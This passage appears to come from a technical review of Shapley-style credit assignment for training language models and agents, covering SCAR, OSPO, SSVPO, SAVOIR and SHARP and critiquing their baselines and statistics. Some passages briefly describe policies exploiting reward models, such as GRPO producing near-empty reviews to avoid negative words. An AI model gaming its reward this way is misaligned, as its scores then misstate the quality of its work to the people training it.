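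Removing the Shapley values lowered accuracy on generated systems from 48.5% to 42.1% for agents and from 36.2% to 24.5% for steps, which suggests that they help. Oddly, the drop was almost twice as large for steps, even though the values are meant to measure agents' importance. The main text also never defines the value of a coalition of agents, so it's unclear what these Shapley values measure.

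The test sample may also be very small. Ma and colleagues set aside 10% of the benchmark for testing, which is about 18 cases across both parts. If the accuracies come from those cases, each case changes the accuracy by more than five percentage points. The figures for the judge that reads the whole log match those from the original benchmark study, so the judges and the new method may have been tested on different cases.

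Ma and colleagues also tried to repair 50 failed runs using their diagnoses. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random changes. This shows that the diagnoses are useful, but a better comparison would have been repairs guided by a judge's diagnosis.

### Better logs and better labels

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these baselines probably understate what current judges can do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, but on their own benchmark of 220 failures, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on Who&When. They also re-examined Who&When and concluded that in at least 21% of its cases nobody could reliably find the cause from the log, because the log records what each agent wrote but not what the agent was shown.

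On their own benchmark, giving a judge the missing inputs and a description of the system raised its accuracy at finding the step from 16% to 28%. This 12-point gain required no causal method and is about as large as Ma and colleagues' lead over the best judge on Who&When. A judge that could search the complete log reached 30.3%, and letting it rerun parts of the task raised this to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than complete logs gave.

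Labels like these are also a poor test of a Shapley division. They name only one step, so if two mistakes caused a failure together, a method that correctly splits the blame equally between them still has to pick one. The labels are also human judgements. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the failures independently, agreement on the decisive step was only moderate to substantial, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), before discussion settled the unclear cases.

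In both benchmarks, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. This is close to Shah's rule for a single cause, since redrawing a step can no longer rescue the run once failure is inevitable. The rule would therefore be a natural candidate to test on these benchmarks, but Shah reports no results on either.

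## Training experiments on text scored by a reward model

Finding the right steps is useful in training only if it leads to a better model. The first experiments to test whether Shapley-style credit does so used scorers that accept incomplete text. A reward model can score a response with gaps, and a search engine accepts a query of any length, so both can evaluate coalitions with little compute.

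### SCAR on reviews, summaries and instructions

Cao and colleagues trained three models with PPO, on tasks with very different response lengths:

| | Film reviews | Summaries | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | continue a review positively | summarise a Reddit post | answer a request helpfully |
| Model trained | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1B | OpenLLaMA-7B |
| Source of the reward | sentiment classifier | 1B-parameter reward model | 3B-parameter reward model |
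| Response length in tokens | 16–24 | 53 | 8–256 |

For the film reviews, GPT-2 receives the first four to eight tokens of a real review and writes the rest. The reward model for summaries was trained on 92,000 human choices between two summaries, and its scores match the human choice on about 74% of validation pairs. SCAR gives each segment's Shapley value as a reward at the segment's last token.

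The experiments compare SCAR with three other ways of distributing the reward. Ordinary training gives all of it at the end. An even spread gives every token the same amount. Attention-based credit, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the reward in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights control how much the model draws on each token when it computes the score. The reward model calculates them anyway, so this division takes almost no extra computation.

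The table gives the average reward on test prompts, over five random seeds. (Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, repeats these results in a later research proposal.)

| Task | Final reward only | Even spread | Attention-based credit | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
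| Instructions | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR has the highest average on all three tasks, but its lead over attention-based credit on film reviews is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the average for attention-based credit has a standard error of about 0.7, nearly as large as the gap of 0.79. The spreads on the instruction task are surprisingly small for five training runs of a 7B model.

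In principle, final-reward training and SCAR have the same best policy, so the gaps reflect how close each run got to it with the chosen settings. All four methods used similar settings, which is fair in one sense, but a learning rate that suits frequent rewards may not suit a single reward at the end.

### How much comes from denser rewards

Denser rewards alone don't explain SCAR's results. Spreading the reward evenly tests the effect of density, because it gives PPO a reward at every token without any information about which tokens mattered. On film reviews it achieves about a third of SCAR's gain over final-reward training (0.87 of 2.41). On summaries it achieves almost none (0.08 of 2.75), and on instructions it does worse than giving the whole reward at the end.

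However, even spread is a weaker control than it looks, so beating it is a fairly low bar. PPO updates each token using its reward-to-go. If a response has 100 tokens and each gets 1% of the reward, the last token's reward-to-go includes only 1% of its effect on the score. The penalty for straying from the starting model still applies in full, so it can easily outweigh the reward near the end. This problem gets worse with length, which fits the results in the table, where even spread helps with the shortest responses, makes little difference to summaries and hurts on instructions, where responses can be longest. The three tasks differ in many other ways, though, so they can't confirm this explanation.

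Early rewards can also help PPO for a reason unrelated to fairness. PPO usually computes advantages with a setting λ, which gives a reward k tokens later a direct weight of λᵏ. The rest of the signal must come through the network that estimates state values. With λ = 0.95, which Nath and colleagues use for a PPO baseline of their own, a final reward has a direct weight of about 36% for a token 20 positions earlier and 0.6% for a token 100 positions earlier. If the value network is poor, almost any sensible reward in the middle of the text could speed up learning.

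Attention-based credit is a stronger baseline because it depends on the content. It achieves about two thirds of SCAR's gain on film reviews and slightly less than half on summaries, but it also falls below final-reward training on instructions. Cao and colleagues note that attention weights can't be negative, so a phrase that spoils a response can't lose credit. They also find that the weights concentrate near the end. In the film review quoted earlier, the full stop gets a large share of the credit and the words of the complaint get almost none.

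This suggests that SCAR's advantage comes at least partly from distinguishing helpful text from harmful text. It doesn't show that doing so requires averaging over coalitions. The SCAR experiments don't include a comparison with leave-one-out scores from the same reward model, which can also be negative and take less computation. They also don't include a control that shuffles the Shapley values among the segments of each response. Shuffling would keep the density, the total and the mix of positive and negative rewards, and remove only the information about which segment received which reward. Without these comparisons, the experiments provide decent evidence for content-dependent credit but much weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular.

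### Whether a higher reward means better text

The rewards in the table come from the same models used to compute the credit. SCAR queries the reward model many times for each response, while final-reward training queries it once, so SCAR gets more information about how that model scores text, including its errors. The reward model for summaries ranks about a quarter of pairs differently from people, so a mediocre summary can easily get a high score.

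Cao and colleagues therefore also asked other language models to compare responses in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 1,000 summaries, and GPT-4 Turbo judged 1,000 answers to instructions, each without knowing which method had produced which text:

| SCAR's win rate against | Summaries | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| Attention-based credit | 60.3% | 54.9% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so all four win rates are probably better than chance. This is the best evidence that the gains aren't just an artefact of the reward models. But the win rates suggest that reward overstates quality. On summaries, attention-based credit had a much higher reward than final-reward training (2.85 against 1.60), yet SCAR won almost equally often against both. The comparison leaves out even spread, so it is unclear whether SCAR's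 much higher reward than that method corresponds to better text.

On film reviews, SCAR earned more reward than final-reward training when the trained models were the same distance from their starting point, so its advantage wasn't due only to letting the model drift further. This makes it less likely that the higher reward came from gibberish, but a model can also learn to exploit a sentiment classifier with fluent text.

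The models are small and old (GPT-2 dates from 2019, the other two from 2023). More importantly, no response is longer than 256 tokens, and the scores mostly reflect qualities such as tone and helpfulness that build up across a text. Long chains of reasoning would be a harder test because their steps have stronger joint effects.

### Learning how to weight the token scores

SCAR uses its approximate Shapley values directly as rewards. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo and colleagues instead learn how to turn such scores into rewards. As Cao and colleagues describe the method, it estimates a reward for each token with techniques for explaining a model's predictions, then combines these estimates through a shaping function with adjustable parameters. An outer loop searches for good parameters by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier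 trials to choose the next setting to try, and an inner loop trains the policy with the resulting rewards.

The search can in principle give little weight to a token score that doesn't help, but each trial requires some training, in addition to the computation needed for the scores themselves. Nath and colleagues cite this work mainly for its finding of faster learning, which they also report for their own method. That result supports finer credit in general, but a learned combination can't by itself show whether the Shapley-type scores or the fitted weights produced the improvement.

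### Credit for the phrases of a search query

Nath and colleagues developed Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization, or OSPO, mainly for product search. The model reads a shopper's request, reasons about it and writes a more detailed query. A retriever then ranks products by how closely their descriptions match that query. The reward is the ranking's NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant products are all at the top and falls as they move down.

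OSPO assigns credit to the query's phrases by scoring unbroken runs of them. A search engine suits this method better than most reward models, because people often type short, incomplete queries. In one example from Nath and colleagues, adding "coats" to the two phrases before it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.72, a contribution of 0.22. The word's average contribution over all the runs it can join is 0.26.

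OSPO then combines this credit with GRPO's group-relative advantage for the whole response. It gives each token its phrase's value, scales the values to add up to 1, and multiplies them by the number of tokens T and by the response's advantage Â:

$$A_t=T\,\tilde\phi_t\,\hat A$$

Suppose a query has two phrases of five tokens each, with values of 0.3 and 0.1, and the response has an advantage of +2. Each token in the first phrase gets +3 and each token in the second gets +1. The average per token is still +2, so longer queries don't get weaker updates.

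The scaling restores the right total, but a necessary middle phrase can still have a value of zero, as in the earlier example, and then it gets no update.

The formula has a more serious problem when a response is worse than its group's average. If the response's advantage is −2, the more useful phrase gets −3 and the other gets −1, so training discourages the more useful one more strongly. Nath and colleagues state that a token with more credit always gets a higher advantage, but this is true only when the response's advantage is positive. If the values are 0.5 and −0.1, the signs also reverse, so the useful phrase gets −5 and the harmful one gets +1.

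The credit mostly determines how strongly a token is updated, while the comparison between responses determines the direction. This is quite different from rewarding each phrase for its own contribution, but it can still help. Useful phrases should appear more often in above-average responses, so their updates go in the right direction on average, and filler with no credit adds no noise.

### Results in product search

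The main experiments train Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets. ESCI contains real shopping queries. The H&M data has no queries, so Claude Sonnet 3.0 wrote them from customers' purchase histories. The baselines are GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on good examples, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples. OSPO has three versions: one uses the values in proportion, one limits extreme advantages, and one uses only the ranking of the values.

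| Training method | NDCG on ESCI | NDCG on H&M |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.398 | 0.373 |
| DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| OSPO, ranked | 0.485 | 0.399 |
| OSPO, limited | 0.495 | 0.403 |
| OSPO, proportional | 0.522 | 0.436 |

OSPO's lead over GRPO is large, but GRPO's results were oddly poor. A Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 billion parameters and no further training scored 0.439 on ESCI, more than the 7B model scored after GRPO training. On H&M, GRPO's test performance collapsed between about steps 400 and 750, although its training reward ended up higher than OSPO's (0.760 against 0.698). These runs omitted the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a standard protection against such a collapse. OSPO's stability without the penalty is an advantage, but phrase-level credit may add less to a well-tuned GRPO run than the table suggests.

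A smaller experiment on H&M gives a better comparison. It restores the penalty, starts every method from the same fine-tuned model, and includes two methods that assign finer credit than GRPO. PPO uses learned estimates of state value, and GRPO-λ adjusts credit by distance along the text.

| Method | NDCG, 1.5B model | NDCG, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.306 | 0.390 |
| GRPO | 0.307 | 0.385 |
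| GRPO-λ | 0.317 | 0.393 |
| PPO | 0.333 | 0.403 |
| OSPO, proportional | 0.361 | 0.422 |

PPO achieves about half of OSPO's gain over GRPO at both sizes, so some of the benefit does not require coalitions. The remaining gain is modest but consistent. Nath and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs of each model, which accounts for randomness in its answers but not for variation between training runs.

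They also report that OSPO reached an NDCG of 0.85 on fashion search in about 400 steps, while GRPO needed more than 800. Complete OSPO runs took about 1.6 times as long as GRPO runs with the same number of steps, so OSPO would take roughly 20% less time than GRPO if it needed half as many steps.

### Other retrievers and other tasks

One experiment tested robustness by replacing the retriever after training. On ESCI, OSPO still scored clearly higher than GRPO, although two of the paper's tables give different figures for what appears to be the same test: 0.394 against 0.301 in one, and 0.369 against 0.226 in the other. On H&M, OSPO scored 0.190 and GRPO 0.184, but the untrained 1.5B model scored higher than both, at 0.216. The evidence that OSPO learns queries that work with any retriever therefore comes only from ESCI.

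In another task, the model summarises a customer's preferences, and a reward model replaces the retriever. The players are the sentences of the summary. A separate reward model compared the results in pairs. Proportional OSPO won 49.1% of its comparisons with GRPO and lost 42.5%. Counting ties as half a win gives about 53%. With roughly 450 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 points, so OSPO's lead could easily be chance. Its large gains in search therefore don't clearly carry over to longer text scored by a reward model.

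OSPO did much better than GRPO over three seeds on film reviews with GPT-2, a setup similar to SCAR's. GRPO broke down here too, and by about step 300 it was producing almost empty reviews, which avoid negative words because they contain almost no text. SCAR's version of the task prevents this by requiring at least 16 tokens. OSPO also beat GRPO-λ and DAPO, another variant of GRPO. Neither of these collapsed in this way, so OSPO's advantage didn't come only from avoiding empty text.

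### Whether the coalitions matter

GRPO already gives every token the same advantage, so comparing it with OSPO tests uneven credit against even credit, but not whether Shapley-style averaging is a good way to make the credit uneven.

Nath and colleagues tested several methods of assigning credit to phrases by comparing each phrase's credit with how well the phrase performs as a query by itself. The rank correlation was 0.289 for OSPO's values and 0.078 for attention weights. The comparison favours OSPO partly by construction, because a phrase's score by itself is one of the contributions that OSPO averages. If that score is the right standard, one could use it directly as the credit and skip the other coalitions.

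The tests of coalition width include almost exactly this alternative, because when a coalition can contain only one phrase, a phrase's credit is normally its own score. On H&M, this version had the highest average NDCG during training of the eight settings, but they ranged only from 0.686 to 0.691. On ESCI, it scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for coalitions of up to eight phrases.

The ESCI difference is hard to interpret because the results are noisy. Maximum widths of 8, 12 and 16 allow almost the same coalitions when a query has about eight phrases, yet the scores were 0.782, 0.595 and 0.764. Tests on 100 separate H&M queries give some evidence that wider coalitions work better, since models trained with narrow ones improved quickly and then got worse. With a maximum width of two, NDCG fell from 0.75 at step 200 to 0.44 at step 1,000, while a maximum width of four gave the best final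 score.

NDCG on ESCI fell to between 0.04 and 0.16 when coalitions could have gaps. But those runs sampled only 8 or 16 coalitions per response, while the best contiguous version could sample up to 96, so the drop may come from poor estimates as well as incoherent queries. A fair test would give both versions the same sampling limit, include the single-phrase score as a baseline, and use several training seeds.

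## Training experiments on reasoning, dialogue and agents

A reward model can score an unfinished film review, but an unfinished proof has no answer to check and an unfinished negotiation has no result. Shapley methods for reasoning, dialogue and agents therefore need another way to value a partial trajectory. Of three methods from 2026, one rearranges the steps of a solution, another plays a shortened conversation to its end, and the third hides one agent's work from the others.

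### Rearranging the steps of a solution

In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) train language models on mathematics, giving each step a credit called the Sequential Shapley Value. To measure what a step adds, they reorder the steps of a solution into alternative chains. They call the framework an "insertion MDP", a decision process built around inserting steps into a chain.

The joining order in Shapley's formula doesn't normally change the order of the text. SCAR, for example, keeps every phrase in its original place. Moving the steps themselves is a bigger change, since most steps in a solution use earlier ones. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is a valid argument. Even if the solution consists of two independent five-step derivations, only 252 orders (about 0.007%) keep every step after the ones it needs.

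So almost every reordered chain fails as a proof. A language model may still be able to use it, because it can read "x = 7" and "2x = 14" in either order and use both. If so, a step's credit measures how much its content helps the model reach the answer, whether or not the step follows from those before it.

Averaging over orders favours steps that state results. Suppose a derivation alone raises the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and a final line stating the answer raises it to 1 with or without the derivation. In the order the model wrote them, the derivation adds 0.6 and the final line adds 0.2. In the reverse order, the final line adds 0.8 and the derivation adds nothing. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.3 for the derivation and 0.5 for the final line.

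Reordering the steps can also change the total credit. If the scorer reads the steps in their new order, the contributions along each order add up to the value of that reordered chain minus the value of the prompt alone. In the three-segment word problem, the total to divide was 0.8. If each of the other five orders succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 1, the average credits add up to only 0.55. *SSVPO* includes a proof that its credits are fair, but fairness axioms take the values of the chains as given.

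The method uses each step's Shapley value as the baseline, which a trainer subtracts from the reward to get the advantage before updating the policy. Subtracting a baseline is harmless if it is the same for every action the model could have taken at that point. A step's Shapley value depends on the step's content, so the usual argument doesn't apply, but the paper gives its own argument that the choice is consistent with PPO. The method also treats steps with a Shapley value of zero as ones it can cut, which carries some risk because they may still matter.

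On seven benchmarks, SSVPO outperformed three methods that use only the outcome (RLOO, GRPO and DAPO) and two that assign finer credit (VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization). Compared with "vanilla methods", it improved accuracy by up to 11.6%, used up to 18.1% fewer tokens and had up to 1.6 times the "reasoning efficiency". Because these are the largest gains and the comparison is with vanilla methods, the lead over the two finer-credit methods could be much smaller. The token saving also excludes the training compute used to score reordered chains.

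### Playing a shortened conversation to its end

Leaving out a remark disrupts a conversation less than leaving out a step disrupts a proof, because people can carry on without it. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations in which each side has a private goal, such as selling a furniture set for more than $172.50. GPT-4o rates the finished dialogue, with up to 10 points for reaching the goal.

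The players are the agent's utterances. To value a coalition, the method rebuilds the dialogue from only the coalition's utterances and the partner's replies to them. It then simulates two complete continuations and averages their scores, which weight the goal at 0.5, the relationship at 0.3 and exchanging knowledge at 0.2.

Because the dialogue continues, the agent can still say what the coalition left out. An offer the model would make anyway therefore gets little credit, much as when Shah's tool redraws missing steps. But the new text comes at the end instead of in the gap, so the partner may still be responding to an offer that has been removed.

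In one example, Mia wants to finish a video game level and Benjamin wants help with a speech. The expected score is 5.0 without any of Mia's four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. Her refined offer, to finish in five minutes and write a detailed outline, gets 1.5 points of the 3-point increase. Her first offer gets 0.8, her opening statement 0.4 and her closing remark 0.3.

Feng and colleagues then rescale these values to run from 0 to 10. The refined offer gets 10 and the closing remark gets 0, even though the remark helped. The best line in a disastrous negotiation would also get 10. Symmetry is the only one of the four axioms that still holds after rescaling.

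Stretching also magnifies noise. Suppose the scores of repeated dialogues have a standard deviation of one point. With four utterances and two dialogues per coalition, each Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.4, even if the method evaluates every coalition. On the stretched scale in Mia's example, this error is about 3.4 points out of 10.

A reward model first learns to predict the values from an utterance and the dialogue before it, which averages out some of this noise. GRPO then trains the policy on those predictions, so reinforcement learning doesn't require evaluating coalitions.

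KernelSHAP estimates the values from 12n + 2 coalitions for n utterances, up to a limit of 200. For a typical dialogue with 16 utterances by the agent, the paper gives 98 coalitions, and so 196 simulated dialogues, but its formula gives 98 coalitions for 8 utterances. Eight utterances have only 256 possible coalitions, and for six or fewer the formula gives more coalitions than exist.

Labelling the data and training the reward model took about 20 hours on two A100 GPUs, compared with about 60 hours for the rest of the training. (The paper describes its 7,500 labelled items as dialogues in one place and as utterances in another. With 196 simulations per dialogue, that is the difference between about 1.5 million simulated dialogues and about 180,000.)

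The table gives average goal scores with GPT-4o as the partner. Sotopia-RL uses a language model to divide the final score among the utterances. EPO and DSI are other ways of training social agents.

| Model or method | All 90 scenarios | 14 hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 6.68 |
| EPO | 8.41 | 6.81 |
| DSI | 8.15 | 6.87 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
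| SAVOIR | 8.42 | 7.18 |

On the hard scenarios, SAVOIR's score of 7.18 is 7.5% higher than Sotopia-RL's, 4.5% higher than DSI's and 3% higher than GPT-4o's. Feng and colleagues describe the 7.5% as the gain over the strongest baseline, although DSI and GPT-4o both scored higher than Sotopia-RL. Across all 90 scenarios, SAVOIR and EPO score almost the same. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR's lead over Sotopia-RL on the hard scenarios shrank from 0.50 to 0.10. With 2,000 labelled episodes instead of 7,500, SAVOIR's score fell to 6.23, below Sotopia-RL's.

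One comparison comes close to testing what averaging over coalitions adds. Rewarding each utterance with the value it has by itself, again estimated from simulated dialogues, gave 6.89 on the hard scenarios, compared with 7.18 for Shapley values. But this gap of 0.29 isn't much larger than the effect of changing the weights of the three scores, a fairly incidental choice that moved the result by up to 0.20. The comparison also leaves out leave-one-out scores and prefix gains, which would have been closer alternatives to Shapley values.

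Another variant keeps the Shapley formula but uses the final score of the complete dialogue as the value of a coalition. It reached 6.96, which the paper presents as evidence for the formula. If that description is taken literally, every coalition has the same value, so the formula gives an equal split at best, and it is unclear what the policy could have learned from that.

Five annotators also compared the credits themselves. They judged SAVOIR's fairer in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 16%, with moderate agreement between annotators. This is decent evidence that credit based on simulation is better than a language model's guess, but any sensible counterfactual score might have done as well.

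### Hiding one worker's result

When several agents share a task, there are fewer players and each one's output is a natural unit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and workers together. The planner splits a question into subtasks, and the workers search the web or run Python code. One Qwen3-8B model plays every role, with different prompts. Each agent's reward combines the team's result (with weight 0.9), the agent's own credit (0.9) and a check that its tool calls were valid (0.1).

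Despite the Shapley name, a worker's credit is its leave-one-out score, calculated by masking that worker's reply. In one example, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. The worker searches the web and finds the correct answer, 92%. When the worker's reply is masked, the planner answers 85% from memory, so the worker gets a credit of 1.

Another example shows how much this credit depends on the answer key. The question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reports that no formal parties existed at the time, and the planner answers accordingly. Without the worker, the planner guesses "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful.

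SHARP's credit for the workers satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, but not efficiency. Its credit for the planner is further from a Shapley value. SHARP calculates it by setting negative worker credits to zero, averaging the results and multiplying by a constant, without testing a run that lacks the planner. A planner whose plan made no difference can therefore receive credit, which violates the null player axiom. Setting negative credits to zero also violates additivity.

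Losing efficiency, the property that the shares sum to the total, does less harm in SHARP than it might. SHARP compares each agent's reward with the same agent's rewards in other attempts at the question and rescales the differences, so the original total matters little. A worker also still receives the team's reward when another worker has duplicated its job.

The bigger weakness is that the credit is usually zero. After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the other 82.6% had none. Some of these calls were probably useless. Others may have found a fact that another worker also found, or belonged to a run that would have failed anyway. Averaging over coalitions would at least give some credit to workers who duplicated each other.

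The paper reports average gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent methods. These figures compare SHARP with the mean of several baselines, some of them untrained. MATPO is a more useful comparison, because it trains a planner and workers on the team's result alone. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
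|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP leads MATPO by 1.75 points on average. Its largest lead, 3.76 points, is on MuSiQue, the only one of the four benchmarks that supplied training questions. The MuSiQue test set has 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

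On the same benchmark, giving individual credit only to the planner raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and giving it only to the workers raised it by 1.0. Giving it to both produced the full 3.76-point gain, which is a strong joint effect if it isn't due to chance. The experiments modestly support crediting agents separately, but they don't test averaging over coalitions because SHARP doesn't use it.

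### Continuing from text the model wrote

Prefix gains can be computed without reordering proofs, shortening conversations or masking agents. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2025) stops at intermediate points in a solution and has the model finish it several times from each one. As Zhang explains, the average result replaces the estimate from PPO's value network. The change in this average from one point to the next is a prefix gain. Segment Policy Optimization (Guo et al., 2025) applies the same idea to longer segments, so it needs fewer continuations.

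Both methods start every continuation from text the model wrote, in its original order. Exact prefix gains also preserve the preference between actions in every state, which Shapley rewards don't. The main drawback is the amount of compute needed, since a long solution has many points to restart from.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, reduce that computation by restarting from a single point. When an attempt fails, their method, SRPO, gives the model its numbered steps and prompts it to identify the first wrong one. SRPO then returns to the text just before that step and samples four new endings. Training compares these endings with one another and updates the model only on the new text. The rest of the batch consists of four ordinary attempts at the whole problem. A control method, RRPO, returns to a random step instead.

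The paper's theoretical analysis shows why the choice of step could matter. Suppose only a fraction p of the points in a trajectory leave room for a clearly better action. A trainer who knew exactly which points these were could need only p² times as many samples as one who restarts from random points. If p is one in ten, that is one hundredth as many samples.

The model's guesses are much less reliable than that. On coding problems with about 17 steps per attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that roughly half of the restarting points the model chose came after the first error. When the kept text had no errors, at least one of the four new endings was correct in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when it contained an error.

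Even so, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster on these problems, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The gain seems to come from choosing where to restart, since restarting at random added little. Estimating Shapley values requires evaluations for every step, including the many that may not matter.

Samanta and colleagues also trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with roughly equal compute of eight rollouts per problem for each method. They included SPO-Tree, a version of Segment Policy Optimization that branches at several points. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent:

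| Method | Olympiad problems | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 26.6 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 26.9 |
| SPO-Tree | 25.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 24.5 |
| RRPO | 25.7 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 39.8 |
| SRPO | 25.5 | 74.9 | 80.6 | 45.5 |

SRPO did better than SPO-Tree in all four columns, but no method improved on the untrained model on the olympiad problems. The large gains were on commonsense and science questions, and the physics result varied widely across the three training runs (standard deviation 11.8 points). This is odd for a method meant to repair faulty steps in mathematics. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, such as a change in how the model presents its final answer.

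### The missing comparison at equal compute

These experiments don't establish whether Shapley credit beats prefix gains with equal compute. Samanta and colleagues roughly equalise compute but don't test a Shapley method. The SSVPO paper reports better results than VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization, but its headline figures measure accuracy and answer length, not the compute used in training. Feng and colleagues reran Sotopia-RL under the same GPU constraints, but SAVOIR also needs compute to simulate the dialogues that label its training data.

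In SHARP, calculating credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. MuSiQue accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, and the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. With the same training time, a trainer without individual credit could have run almost twice as many batches or sampled larger groups. The paper doesn't test whether that would have helped. It might not have, since MATPO's accuracy fluctuated during training.

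Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. Only 19 compared methods using the same models, data and budgets, while another 21 matched these partly. Only half gave a direct figure for the overhead of calculating credit, and just 10 repeated the training to measure random variation.

Zhang also points out that no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better used for many rollouts with crude credit or fewer rollouts with fine credit. Zhang guesses that fine credit becomes more worthwhile as trajectories get longer. This is plausible, but calculating the credit also takes more computation for longer trajectories.

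### Long runs and actions that cannot be undone

Shapley methods are a small part of research on credit assignment. Zhang's survey covers work from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and includes 69 papers, of which 56 propose methods that directly assign credit. Only two of the 69, SCAR and SHARP, have a Shapley or game-theoretic label. (The survey describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, but its formula doesn't. The survey also lists SCAR as tested on the MATH benchmark, although its experiments used film reviews, summaries and instructions.)

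The survey leaves out SSVPO, SAVOIR and OSPO (the search-query method of Nath and colleagues). Adding them would make five Shapley-value papers out of 72, or about 7%. The true share could be lower, because the survey probably omits other kinds of method too.

According to Zhang, researchers have tested credit assignment on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns, while software-engineering agents often take 50 to 100 or more. The Shapley experiments also use actions with limited effects. SSVPO works on mathematical solutions, and SAVOIR on dialogues of 10 to 20 turns between language models. SHARP's workers search the web and run code in a sandbox. Samanta and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work. None of these experiments shows that coalition-based credit improves training on long tool-using trajectories with irreversible actions.

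SHARP's masking would also measure something different if actions had lasting effects. Suppose a worker emails a customer and reports this to the planner. Masking the report hides the email from the planner, but the customer still receives it. The comparison would show how the planner behaves without knowing about the email, but not what would have happened if the worker had never sent it.

Recorded runs can't always fill this gap, as Zhang proves with a small example that can be adapted to an agent. Suppose a server is overloaded in half of all runs, but the log doesn't show it. The agent happens to restart the server exactly when it is overloaded and wait otherwise, and it succeeds every time. In one possible case, restarting always works, while waiting works only when the server isn't overloaded. In another, waiting always works, while restarting works only when the server is overloaded.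 Compared with waiting, restarting raises the average success rate by 0.5 in the first case and lowers it by 0.5 in the second, yet both cases produce identical logs. To tell them apart, someone has to restore the server's state and try the other action.

Even with a simulator that could restore every state, computing Shapley values would take many tokens. The software-engineering agents mentioned at the start use about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, so a single random joining order passes through 63 partial coalitions. If each coalition needs just one rerun, and the agent redoes half of the turns on average, crediting one trajectory takes about 4 million tokens, compared with about 1 million for a GRPO group of eight complete attempts.
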